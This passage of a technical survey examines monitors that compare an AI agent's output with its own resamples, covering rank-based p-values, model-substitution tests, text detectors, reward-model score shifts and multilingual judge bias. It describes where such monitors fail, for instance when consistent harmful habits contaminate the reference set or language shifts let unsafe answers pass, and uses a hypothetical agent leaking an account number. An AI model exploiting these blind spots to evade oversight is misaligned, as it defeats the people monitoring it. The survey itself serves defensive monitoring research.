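For a monitor that sends outputs to human reviewers, the average guarantee is probably enough, because the reviewer will correct an unlucky verdict. An operator who suspends a customer's account because of a single alarm has more reason to draw the extra samples needed for a low resampling risk. In either case, repeating the test until it gives the desired answer invalidates the guarantee. Stoepker and Castro recommend methods that can continue sampling instead of starting again.

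### Quantiles in model training

Developers who train language models also estimate this quantile, often from very few samples. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces the raw score with its quantile. For each prompt, the method samples reference completions from the model as it was before training. An output's new reward is the share of those completions that score no higher than it does. This removes the context shift, as a rank does in a monitor.

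Their own reason for using quantiles is that the training objective contains a normalising constant for each prompt, and the uniform distribution of quantiles gives this constant a simple exact value. They calculate that estimating it from normally distributed raw scores would take about 10⁴⁰ samples at a common setting.

The experiments used between 1 and 20 reference completions per prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the chat dataset Magpie-Air with one reference completion per prompt won 50.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, three completions per prompt gave 49.8%, compared with 47.0% for the best rival. With a Mistral model, the method performed about as well as its rivals. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised the share of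 tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, while the best rival reached 30.2%.

One reference completion is enough here for two reasons that don't apply to monitoring. First, a single reference gives an estimated quantile of either 0 or 1, which is correct on average, and training averages over thousands of prompts. A monitor has to decide about one output. Second, the answers in Magpie-Air came from a stronger model, so they mostly outscored the references. When the training answers came from the reference model itself, as outputs do in monitoring, the results kept improving with more references.

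Matrenok, Menet and colleagues use a larger set, 30 completions per prompt. They study *sharpening*, in which reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but narrows the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Their method gives more weight to rare successes, so it needs accurate ranks near the top. They calculate the error of a 30-completion set exactly, by summing over the 31 possible counts. A completion truly at the 99th percentile outscores all 30 references 74% of the time, and then looks like the best the model can do. When training optimizes for the best of four attempts, the standard deviation of the rank-based reward is 2.6% of the reward's range at the median but 18.3% at the 90th percentile. They suggest generating extra completions where accuracy in the upper tail matters.

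In the mathematics experiments, this stage took at most 5% of the training time, because the completions were sampled once and reused throughout training. A monitor that has a new context at every step can't reuse samples this way.

### Predicting the distribution instead of sampling it

An older method needs no resamples at run time. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses for each training prompt and scored them. They then trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt alone. They assumed the scores are normally distributed, so any quantile is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. They used the 85th percentile as the standard for a good answer.

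A monitor that makes the same assumption could get p-values below the floor of 1/(n + 1) from a handful of resamples. The nine letters in the office example had a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If letter scores are normally distributed, the usual formula for predicting a new observation, which accounts for the small sample, puts the cut-off for a 1% alarm at about 19. The leaking letter, at 40, is far above the cut-off and the dull letter, at 16, is below it, although both had a rank p-value of 0.1.

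The assumption can be wrong. A judge might give most letters a 10 but give one in thirty a 30 because it mentions a password reset. Nine resamples would often miss these letters, and the monitor would then flag all of them, which means flagging letters at more than three times the intended rate. Stoepker and Castro mention a compromise that fits a curve to the upper tail only, but its accuracy also depends on the true shape of the distribution.

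### Adapting the number of rollouts in agents

Many of an agent's steps are routine, which is another reason to vary the number of samples. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) tests TrACE, which chooses an agent's next action by vote. At each step, TrACE samples two candidate actions and takes that action if they match. Otherwise it samples one more at a time until at least three-quarters agree or it reaches a cap of four or eight samples, then takes the most common action.

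On 50 grade-school maths problems, TrACE with a cap of eight used 3.56 calls per problem and matched the 84% accuracy of a vote that always used eight. With a cap of four, it used 33% fewer calls. On 30 tasks in a simulated house, the two caps reduced calls by 39% and 65%. These are small tests on a model with 3 billion parameters, and the household reductions are less impressive than they sound because the extra samples didn't raise the success rate. Every method, including a single call per step, solved 36.7% of the tasks.

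TrACE measures agreement, not suspicion, but the pattern it relies on would also help a monitor. If the model nearly always takes the same action in some context, the first resample will probably be the same as the actual action. If the judge gives identical actions the same score, the two tie, and Besag and Clifford's rule stops after one draw.

### A costed example

Suppose an agent has a context of 20,000 tokens and writes 500 tokens at each step. A judge reads the context and the step and replies with a 20-token score. Assume that reading a token costs 1 unit, writing one costs 5, and rereading one that the system has already processed and stored costs 0.1. These prices are illustrative and would differ between providers.

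The step takes 20,000 + 2,500 = 22,500 units and the judge's check takes 20,000 + 500 + 100 = 20,600, for a total of 43,100. Because all resamples have exactly the same context, both the agent and the judge can reuse it. Each resample then takes 4,500 units to generate and 2,600 to judge, or 7,100 in all. With 99 resamples, the total is 17 times the original 43,100 units, compared with 100 times without reuse. The resamples add 49,500 generated tokens and 99 calls to the judge. Stopping at the first higher score reduces these to averages of about 2,600 tokens and 5.2 calls.

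The delay matters if the action has to wait for the verdict. Suppose each resample takes 12 seconds to generate and judge. Drawing all 99 at the same time takes only 12 seconds but requires generating and judging all 99. Drawing them one by one takes about a minute on average, but 20 minutes if the output outscores them all. In Sethi's experiment, where a single processor did all the work, the 30 household tasks took about 2.5 minutes with one call per step and about 40 minutes with eight.

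A good compromise is to draw resamples in batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 36, and to stop after any batch that contains a score as high as the output's. The chance of needing another batch halves each time, so the monitor needs two batches on average and at most seven. It draws 6.6 resamples on average, compared with 5.2 when drawing one at a time.

Resampling only the outputs with the highest initial scores takes the least compute. The judge already scores every step, so the monitor could resample just the top 5%. How much this reduces sampling depends on why those outputs score high. Most need few draws if their contexts tend to produce high scores, since their ranks are then ordinary, but most need many if they are the most unusual outputs in their own contexts. The last row of the table covers both extremes.

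| Monitor | Mean resamples per step | Cost relative to one step and one check | Mean delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold only | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| 99 resamples at once, context processed anew | 99 | 100 | 12 s | 12 s |
| 99 resamples at once, context reused | 99 | 17.3 | 12 s | 12 s |
| One at a time, stopping early | 5.2 | 1.85 | 62 s | 20 min |
| Growing batches, stopping early | 6.6 | 2.1 | 24 s | 84 s |
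| Growing batches, top 5% of first scores only | 0.3 to 2.6 | 1.05 to 1.4 | 1 to 3 s | 84 s |

The delays leave out the judge's check of the step itself, which every monitor in the table performs.

Screening also lowers the alarm rate, because an output now has to pass two tests before the monitor flags it. But it can bring back the problem that resampling was meant to solve. In the office, security work made up one task in twenty and scored around 60, so a first cut-off at the top 5% would select only security work. The monitor would use all its resamples on harmless security code and none on the letter that scored 40. A first cut-off of 20 would include the letter and hardly any ordinary letters. The first score can therefore be crude, but its cut-off has to be low enough to include unusual outputs in contexts where scores are usually low.

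## Experiments that compare an output with the model's own samples

Most published experiments that compare an output with a model's own samples tested either whether a text came from a particular model or whether an answer was likely to be wrong. The experiments in this section measured how much such a comparison can reveal and how many samples it takes, but they did not test for harmful intent.

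### Checking which model answered

Providers can cut costs by *quantising* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. To detect such changes, *Model Equality Testing* compares about ten responses per prompt from a provider's service with ten from the published weights. It measures the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which they match, and then computes

average similarity among the service's responses + average similarity among the trusted responses − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

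The test's result is close to zero if the models are the same. In simulations with 25 prompts, it typically detected quantisation and watermarking in about three-quarters of trials (median power 77.4%). In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one provider's Llama-3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

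A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send them to the full model. The Rank-Based Uniformity Test (RUT) from Zhu and colleagues is harder to spot because it uses ordinary questions and sends each one to the service only once. It works as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Get one response to each from the service and 100 from a trusted local copy, using the same settings and stopping at 30 tokens.
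2. Score every response with the trusted copy. At each position, list the possible next tokens from most to least likely, find the actual token's place in the list, and take the logarithm of that number. The average over the response is its *log-rank*.
3. For each prompt, compute r, the share of trusted responses with a lower score than the service's response. Ties count for a random fraction. If 60 of the 100 score lower and 10 tie, r is a random number between 0.6 and 0.7.
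4. Sort the n values of r, one per prompt, and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic, ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]². Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would lie if the values were evenly spaced between 0 and 1.
5. Conclude that the models differ if an identical model would produce such a large ω² less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues chose the log-rank over four other scores, including the plain log-probability, because it best separated the responses of different models in a trial comparison.

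Each response carries little evidence. Suppose a substitute model picks slightly more probable tokens, so its values of r are a little too low. Let their probability density fall in a straight line from 1.5 at r = 0 to 0.5 at r = 1, whereas the true model's density is 1 everywhere. Even an r near 0, the strongest evidence of substitution, is only 1.5 times as likely under the substitute as under the true model. The statistic has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant, and it averages 0.24 with ten prompts and 0.99 with a hundred.

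Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of prompts the test needs is inversely proportional to the squared gap between the distribution of r and a uniform one. If the slope in this example were half as steep, the test would need four times as many prompts. A monitor that judges a single output can't pool evidence across prompts.

### How well ranks detect a changed model

Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that use a substitute for only some requests. They varied the substitute's share of requests from 0% to 100% and ran 500 trials at each share. The table gives the rejection rate averaged over all shares. A test that detected nothing would score about 0.05, because it would reject 5% of the time by chance.

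| What the service secretly runs | RUT, which ranks within each prompt | Same scores, pooled across prompts | String similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B in 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B in 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 9B in 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Any of the three in 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | below 0.01 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Mistral or Gemma with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.75–0.82 |

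RUT also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data, whether the examples were harmless or harmful. It again had the highest power of the three tests when the provider substituted a completely different model.

The tests in the second and third columns both use log-rank scores from the same number of responses, but the pooled test ignores which prompt each score belongs to, as a fixed monitoring threshold does. Ranking within prompts raised the rate for 4-bit Gemma from 0.02 to 0.39. Part of this gap arises because the pooled test was too conservative. It flagged identical models as different in at most 0.4% of trials, although its nominal rate was 5%. When a jailbreak prompt changed the responses a lot, ranking within prompts made little difference.

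Zhu and colleagues then tested live services, treating a rejection rate above 50% as a significant deviation. RUT rejected two companies' versions of Llama in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% for the true model run locally on a different processor. It rejected a hosted Gemma in 31% of trials and a hosted Mistral in 19%.

The string-similarity test rejected the same Mistral service every time because each response was missing a space at the start, which misaligned the text with the reference. Restoring the space reduced the rejection rate to 21%. A monitor can make the same kind of mistake if formatting affects its score.

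RUT needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it against a provider who knows the method and sends only selected prompts to the substitute model.

The jailbreak result is the closest to a safety application. It depended on drawing the reference responses from a trusted copy that had not received the hidden instruction. If the copy had received the instruction too, its responses would have changed in the same way and the ranks would have been uniform. An operator who suspects one part of a context, such as a web page that an agent has read, could therefore leave that part out when sampling the reference responses. The comparison would then show whether the page had changed the model's behaviour, but not whether the change was harmful. RUT detected both harmless and harmful fine-tuning.

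### Replaying the same random choices

RUT has to allow for every response that the true model might have given. A verifier who knows the random numbers behind a response can narrow these down to nearly a single response. In many systems, the model gives each possible next token a *logit*, a number that is higher for likelier tokens. The software adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a *seed*, a starting number that determines the series of random numbers. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the choice.

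*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in its Token-DiFR method. Suppose the temperature is 1, two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, and the seed gives them noise of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the true model picks the first token. A quantised model might have logits of 1.9 and 1.2, which give totals of 2.2 and 2.3, so it picks the second. The verifier scores that choice by the gap between the true model's two totals, 2.3 − 2.1 = 0.2. A matching token scores zero, and the verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

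In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider ran the right model. Where a token differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. The mismatches come from rounding, which depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers and can vary with the hardware and the number of users. The verifier needs only one pass over the finished text, whereas RUT draws 100 responses per prompt.

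Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the model's store of earlier computations. Token-DiFR needs many tokens to detect small changes because a slightly altered model still picks the same token more than 95% of the time. RUT received up to 3,000 tokens from the service in each trial and could barely detect 8-bit weights, which are a different change from compressing the store.

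The seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how improbable the tokens are on average under the trusted model, but many texts can have the same average. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average matched the trusted model's, this check did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR remained accurate because very few texts can match a replay token by token.

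Operators can use the method to check their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts.

Replaying the seed would not have caught the leak in the office's letter. The true model wrote the letter, so the replay would produce the same account number and every token would match. The method could catch tampering after the model has run, for example by software that swaps tokens to hide a message in the text. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a use of this kind. To judge what the model wrote, a monitor needs resamples with new seeds, because a replay only reproduces the letter and gives no range of outputs to compare it with.

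### Comparing each token with its alternatives

An older line of research asks whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Machine-written text tends to consist of likelier tokens, but some passages are easy to predict whoever wrote them. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, correct for this with the score

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ.

Here log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text x. To find μ and σ, the method replaces every token with a random draw from the model's distribution at that position, given the original preceding text. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the sum over many such draws. Because the preceding text stays the same, one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all the alternatives.

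DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, made about a hundred rewrites of each passage and scored them separately. It took about 22 hours to process a collection of texts that Fast-DetectGPT processed in 4 minutes.

Correcting for context made a large difference. On text from five older models, the log-probability alone had an AUC of 0.868, and the entropy alone (the negative of μ) had 0.505, barely better than chance. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines the two, had an AUC of 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT.

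Machine-written passages scored about 3 on average and human ones about 0. If a passage came from exactly the distribution that supplies μ, the numerator would average zero, like the centred token score in the research on repetitive loops. An average of 3 therefore implies that the machine-written passages came from a distribution that favoured likely tokens more strongly, as happens when the sampling software discards unlikely ones. Similarly, if a monitor's resamples used slightly different settings from the actual output, the mismatch could look like a strong signal while having nothing to do with harm.

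Newer text is harder to classify. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used 32,000 texts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. Fast-DetectGPT's AUC on this collection was 0.600. At the thresholds used, it classified 58.7% of the texts correctly, compared with 61.5% for log-probability alone.

FIBER combines the Fast-DetectGPT score with yes-or-no results from 13 other detectors. It uses the detectors' past successes and failures to estimate how likely each pattern of results would be for human and for machine text. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.664. But on a dataset that FIBER had not trained on, Fast-DetectGPT alone did better, with 0.922 against FIBER's 0.889.

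Outsiders can't read the full token probabilities of a closed model, so a detector has to take μ and σ from another model. That can't be the whole reason for the decline, because Fast-DetectGPT also used another model and had earlier reached 0.934 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A monitor run by the model's developer can use the model's own probabilities, but it needs a score that measures harm, and how typical the tokens are is a weak indicator of harm.

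### Agents that disagree with themselves

Other researchers use samples from one model to predict errors. If an agent gives several different answers to a question that has only one correct answer, at most one of them can be right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether this variation predicts failure. Agents built on four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each question required combining facts from several passages, which the agent could search for and open.

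| Model | Different action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy with at most 2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUC for predicting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 87% | 41% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82% | 65% | 0.71 |

The AUCs are for predicting whether the most common of the ten answers is wrong. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Mehta reports the best of several measures of variation for each model.

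They also compare different questions with one another, and much of the signal arises because hard questions cause both variation and errors. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and adjusted for it. The correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was then −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude, which was right so often that there were few errors to predict.

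Agreement was more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing an answer. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87% or 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained about one point. Voting helped little because the runs often made the same mistake. Of Claude's errors, 61% were on questions where it used at most two action sequences, compared with 25% of Llama's.

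The sampling settings also affect agreement. On 20 of the questions, Claude and Gemini each took the same actions in every run at a temperature of 0, but were no more accurate than at 0.7. Even at 0.7, the Gemini service returned identical action sequences more than 99% of the time until Mehta changed a second setting. Anyone who missed this fault would have mistaken the agreement for very high confidence.

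On 50 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, the four models ranked in the same order, with Claude the most consistent and Llama the least. Mehta had success rates for only ten of these tasks, so this part of the study doesn't show whether variation predicts failure in programming.

Variation among resamples is more useful as background for judging one action than as a warning sign, because a monitor that treated variation as suspicious would mostly flag hard tasks. If nine resamples open the same file and the actual agent deletes it, the deletion stands out far more than it would if the nine had all acted differently. Mehta's experiment didn't test this use, because it scored whole questions and never compared one run with the other nine.

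### Errors that appear in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call repeated mistakes like Claude's *self-consistent errors*. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

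Requiring the same wrong answer in all 15 samples is a fairly loose standard. A model that gives a certain wrong answer 95% of the time will repeat it in all 15 samples with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. Some errors that meet the standard would therefore vary if one drew more samples.

Tan and colleagues counted errors on science and trivia questions for nine models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Resampling can't reveal self-consistent errors, and these will make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. This trend may not hold for today's largest systems, which are bigger than any of the models tested.

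They then tested four ways of detecting errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUCs across the models and the two sets of questions.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, which measures how much the samples differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
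| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a classifier on a second model's activations | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition. When every sample means the same thing, the entropy is at its minimum, so no correct answer can score lower. The drop in performance for the other methods is more informative, because they don't measure agreement between samples. Even a classifier that uses the model's internal activations was worse at telling these errors from correct answers.

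A second model helps because different models seldom make the same consistent mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another classifier on the second model's activations. They combined the two scores as

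(1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score,

choosing the weight λ that worked best on validation data.

For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the science questions, the first model's activations alone gave an AUC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama alone reached 0.874, so the first model's activations contributed very little to that result. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best λ was 1, which discards the first model's score.

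When a model makes the same error across its samples, the error contaminates a monitor's reference set, as the backdoors did in the example of the office's security code. The agreement between the output and the samples could even look reassuring. A model might also repeat a harmful action on purpose, but these experiments tested only factual mistakes.

A monitor could also use a second model, either as the judge or as the source of part of the reference set. This would work only if the two models' harmful tendencies overlap as little as their factual errors. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models and concerns trivia and science, so it is weak evidence about harm. If both models learned the same harmful habit from similar training data, the second model would not help detect it. Harmless differences between the models would also cause false alarms if the reference set included the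 second model's samples.

### Warnings halfway through a long task

A warning of failure is most useful before an agent has finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when signs of failure appear in long research tasks. They tested five models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters on three sets of difficult questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, using up to 80 tool calls, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step.

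At the end of a run, the stated confidence predicted failure with a mean AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither the confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and after 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

Li, Yu and colleagues think the main reason is that agents keep changing direction. In one run, an agent looked for a headmaster who later became an ambassador. It searched first for ambassadors, then for schools with a Nobel laureate, and then for both together. Its confidence of 70% at the first step applied to a search it soon gave up. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. Before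 the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to success, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlations had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

Programming agents change direction less often, perhaps because their actions alter files and are harder to abandon. On a set of command-line tasks, stated confidence halfway through had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

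These halfway results come from single runs. Li, Yu and colleagues did compare eight runs of the same task, but only after all of them had finished. For the two models they tested this way, the better measures of disagreement had AUCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. Stated confidence usually did better, at 0.74 to 0.92. Mehta found the opposite on shorter tasks, where disagreement had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.74 and stated confidence only 0.48 to 0.55. The studies used different tasks, models and ways of asking for confidence, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal.

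Mehta's study also has the closest evidence on comparing runs early: agreement between the agents' actions at the second step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.60. Resampling the first few actions therefore probably won't help an operator much in predicting failure.

For research tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, this gave higher accuracy than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped. Restarting works because searching and reading do no lasting damage, but it can't undo an action such as emailing a customer's account number to a stranger.

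However, harmful actions may be easier to detect early than failure. Whether a research task will fail depends partly on searches that the agent hasn't made yet. But once the agent has written the account number in the letter, a monitor can judge that step without predicting how the task will end.

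## Experiments on relative and absolute scores from a judge

Once the office agent has written the account number, the monitor relies on its judge's score for the letter. In the invented numbers, harmless security code scored 50 points higher than harmless letters, and researchers have found large shifts of this kind in real judges. Comparing outputs within a context removes much of the shift but can also discard useful information. Most of these experiments scored quality rather than suspicion, so a high score means a good answer and a filter stops low-scoring answers.

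### Why a reward model has no fixed zero

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer people preferred. The standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

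1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The probability of a preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give 73%, and so do scores of 52 and 51.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt, does not change the training loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within each prompt. However, a fixed threshold may then accept every answer to one prompt and none to another. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". The constant c(x) is a context shift that the training data do not determine, and subtracting the resamples' mean score cancels it exactly.

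One proposed remedy is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. The difference in scores then contains c(x₁) − c(x₂), which doesn't cancel. If an answer to one prompt scores 2 and an answer to another scores 1, the predicted preference for the first is 73%. Adding 3 to all scores for the second prompt lowers that to 12%, so the annotator's label is evidence about the constant. Enough such comparisons would put all prompts on one scale.

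In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained reward models on 40,000 pairs of answers, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They tested pairing answers to different prompts because two answers to one prompt are often about equally good, which leads annotators to mislabel many pairs, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better than those trained on same-prompt pairs at picking the best of 500 answers, especially when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality.

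This doesn't show that the scores became comparable across prompts, because picking the best answer to one prompt doesn't depend on c(x). Human annotators might also struggle to compare answers to different prompts, because it is hard to say whether a clumsy letter is better or worse than a slow piece of code.

Training on ratings of individual answers also determines the constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They split the training error into two parts, one for differences between answers to the same prompt and one for the prompt's mean, and trained models with and without the second part. They then used each model to select the top-scoring 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts.

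With the larger of two model sizes, including the mean raised the average human rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points. The model without the mean was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly compared with 75.3%. A developer who tested only accuracy on pairs would therefore have picked the model that works less well with a threshold.

### How much scores vary between prompts

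The same paper measures how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts. In HelpSteer2, a later dataset, almost none of the variance in human ratings does, so people rated the answers to one prompt about as highly on average as the answers to another. For six reward models, however, the share was between 34% and 64%. It was 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5, which were instructed to rate answers.

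A share of one half means that the variance between prompts equals the variance within them. In the two-variance model, subtracting the mean score of ten resamples helps once the variance between prompts exceeds a tenth of the variance within them, provided the shift in scores between prompts is unrelated to harm.

The missing constant in Bradley–Terry training can't be the only cause, because three of the six reward models learned from individual ratings and the Claude judges were given a rating scale in their instructions. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the shares for the Claude judges changed by less than 6 percentage points. The judges' scores therefore probably depended on something that answers to the same prompt have in common, such as their topic.

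Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In HelpSteer2, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers in HelpSteer2, because the answers in the two datasets came from different sources.

### One threshold in two languages

A good translation has the same content as the original, so a difference in score must come from the language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) used pairs of better and worse answers in English and 22 professional translations. They tested four language models (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) prompted to rate answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how scores shifted between languages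 using the worse answer of each pair.

The four prompted judges gave the same content an average score of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian, a range of half a point. The reward models tended to score languages with less text on the web higher (rank correlation −0.81), and they scored English lowest. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern. On safety prompts, their average scores differed by 0.63 and 1.28 points respectively between the most leniently and most strictly scored languages.

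Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. Answers in languages whose text was less predictable to the model did receive higher scores. But within a single language, less predictable answers often received lower scores, so uncertainty can't explain the whole shift.

Accuracy on pairs did not reveal most of the problem. On the safety data, the four reward models ranked 90% to 93% of English pairs correctly, but each model's accuracy in its worst language was 12 to 16 points lower. One model ranked only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly. Accuracy was therefore less stable across languages than the paper claims. Comparing outputs within a language removes the shift, but it can't fix the lower accuracy.

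To test how the shift affects a filter, the researchers set one threshold for all languages at the median score. The table gives the results for the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B on safety data. The last row is an estimate for a stricter threshold, assuming scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both languages.

| | English | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 93% | 87% |
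| Answers that pass at the median threshold | 23% | 67% |
| Answers that pass at a stricter threshold (estimate) | 5% | 32% |

Of 1,000 such answers in each language, 230 would pass in English and 670 in Ukrainian. If the scores are normally distributed, this is a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, and an operator who tuned the filter in English until only 5% passed would let through six times as many in Ukrainian. Not all of the answers let through would be harmful, because the data also include borderline prompts that test for excessive caution.

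One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse answer, which accepts the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter stopped it only in English. The better answer scored higher than the worse one in both languages.

Subtracting each language's average score reduced the gap in pass rates between the most and least accepted languages on safety data from 36.9 to 12.2 percentage points, averaged over the four reward models. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in the spread of scores. English scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 5.92, compared with 4.69 for Persian. Translation also changed the scores of some answers more than others.

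Subtracting each language's average is equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each language, so the monitor has to identify the language of its input. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a language detector labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. Under the English threshold, 75% of the mixed prompts passed, compared with 50% of purely English ones.

Resamples would avoid this problem without a detector because their context contains the same mixture of languages. But the outputs must also share a language. If the model usually replies in English and the actual reply is in Hindi, the judge's leniency towards Hindi affects only that reply, and subtracting the resamples' mean won't remove it.

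### When subtraction made the results worse

In HelpSteer, unlike in HelpSteer2, 26% of the variance in human ratings lies between prompts, so a prompt's average score carries information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the mean score of 12 reference answers to each prompt and then selected the top 30% of answers again. The selected answers were worse than before with all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and with the Claude judges, by 0.10 points for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku.

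Those losses are large for this dataset. Selecting answers by raw score gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, while random selection would give 2.83. In the worst case, subtraction removed about three-quarters of the judge's advantage over chance, because it selected more answers to prompts for which all the answers were poor.

The reference answers came from two small models that hadn't written the rated answers, so this only approximated resampling. But subtracting the mean score of the other rated answers to the same prompt also lowered quality. The selection tests left out HelpSteer2, where subtraction should have the best chance of helping because human ratings hardly vary between prompts.

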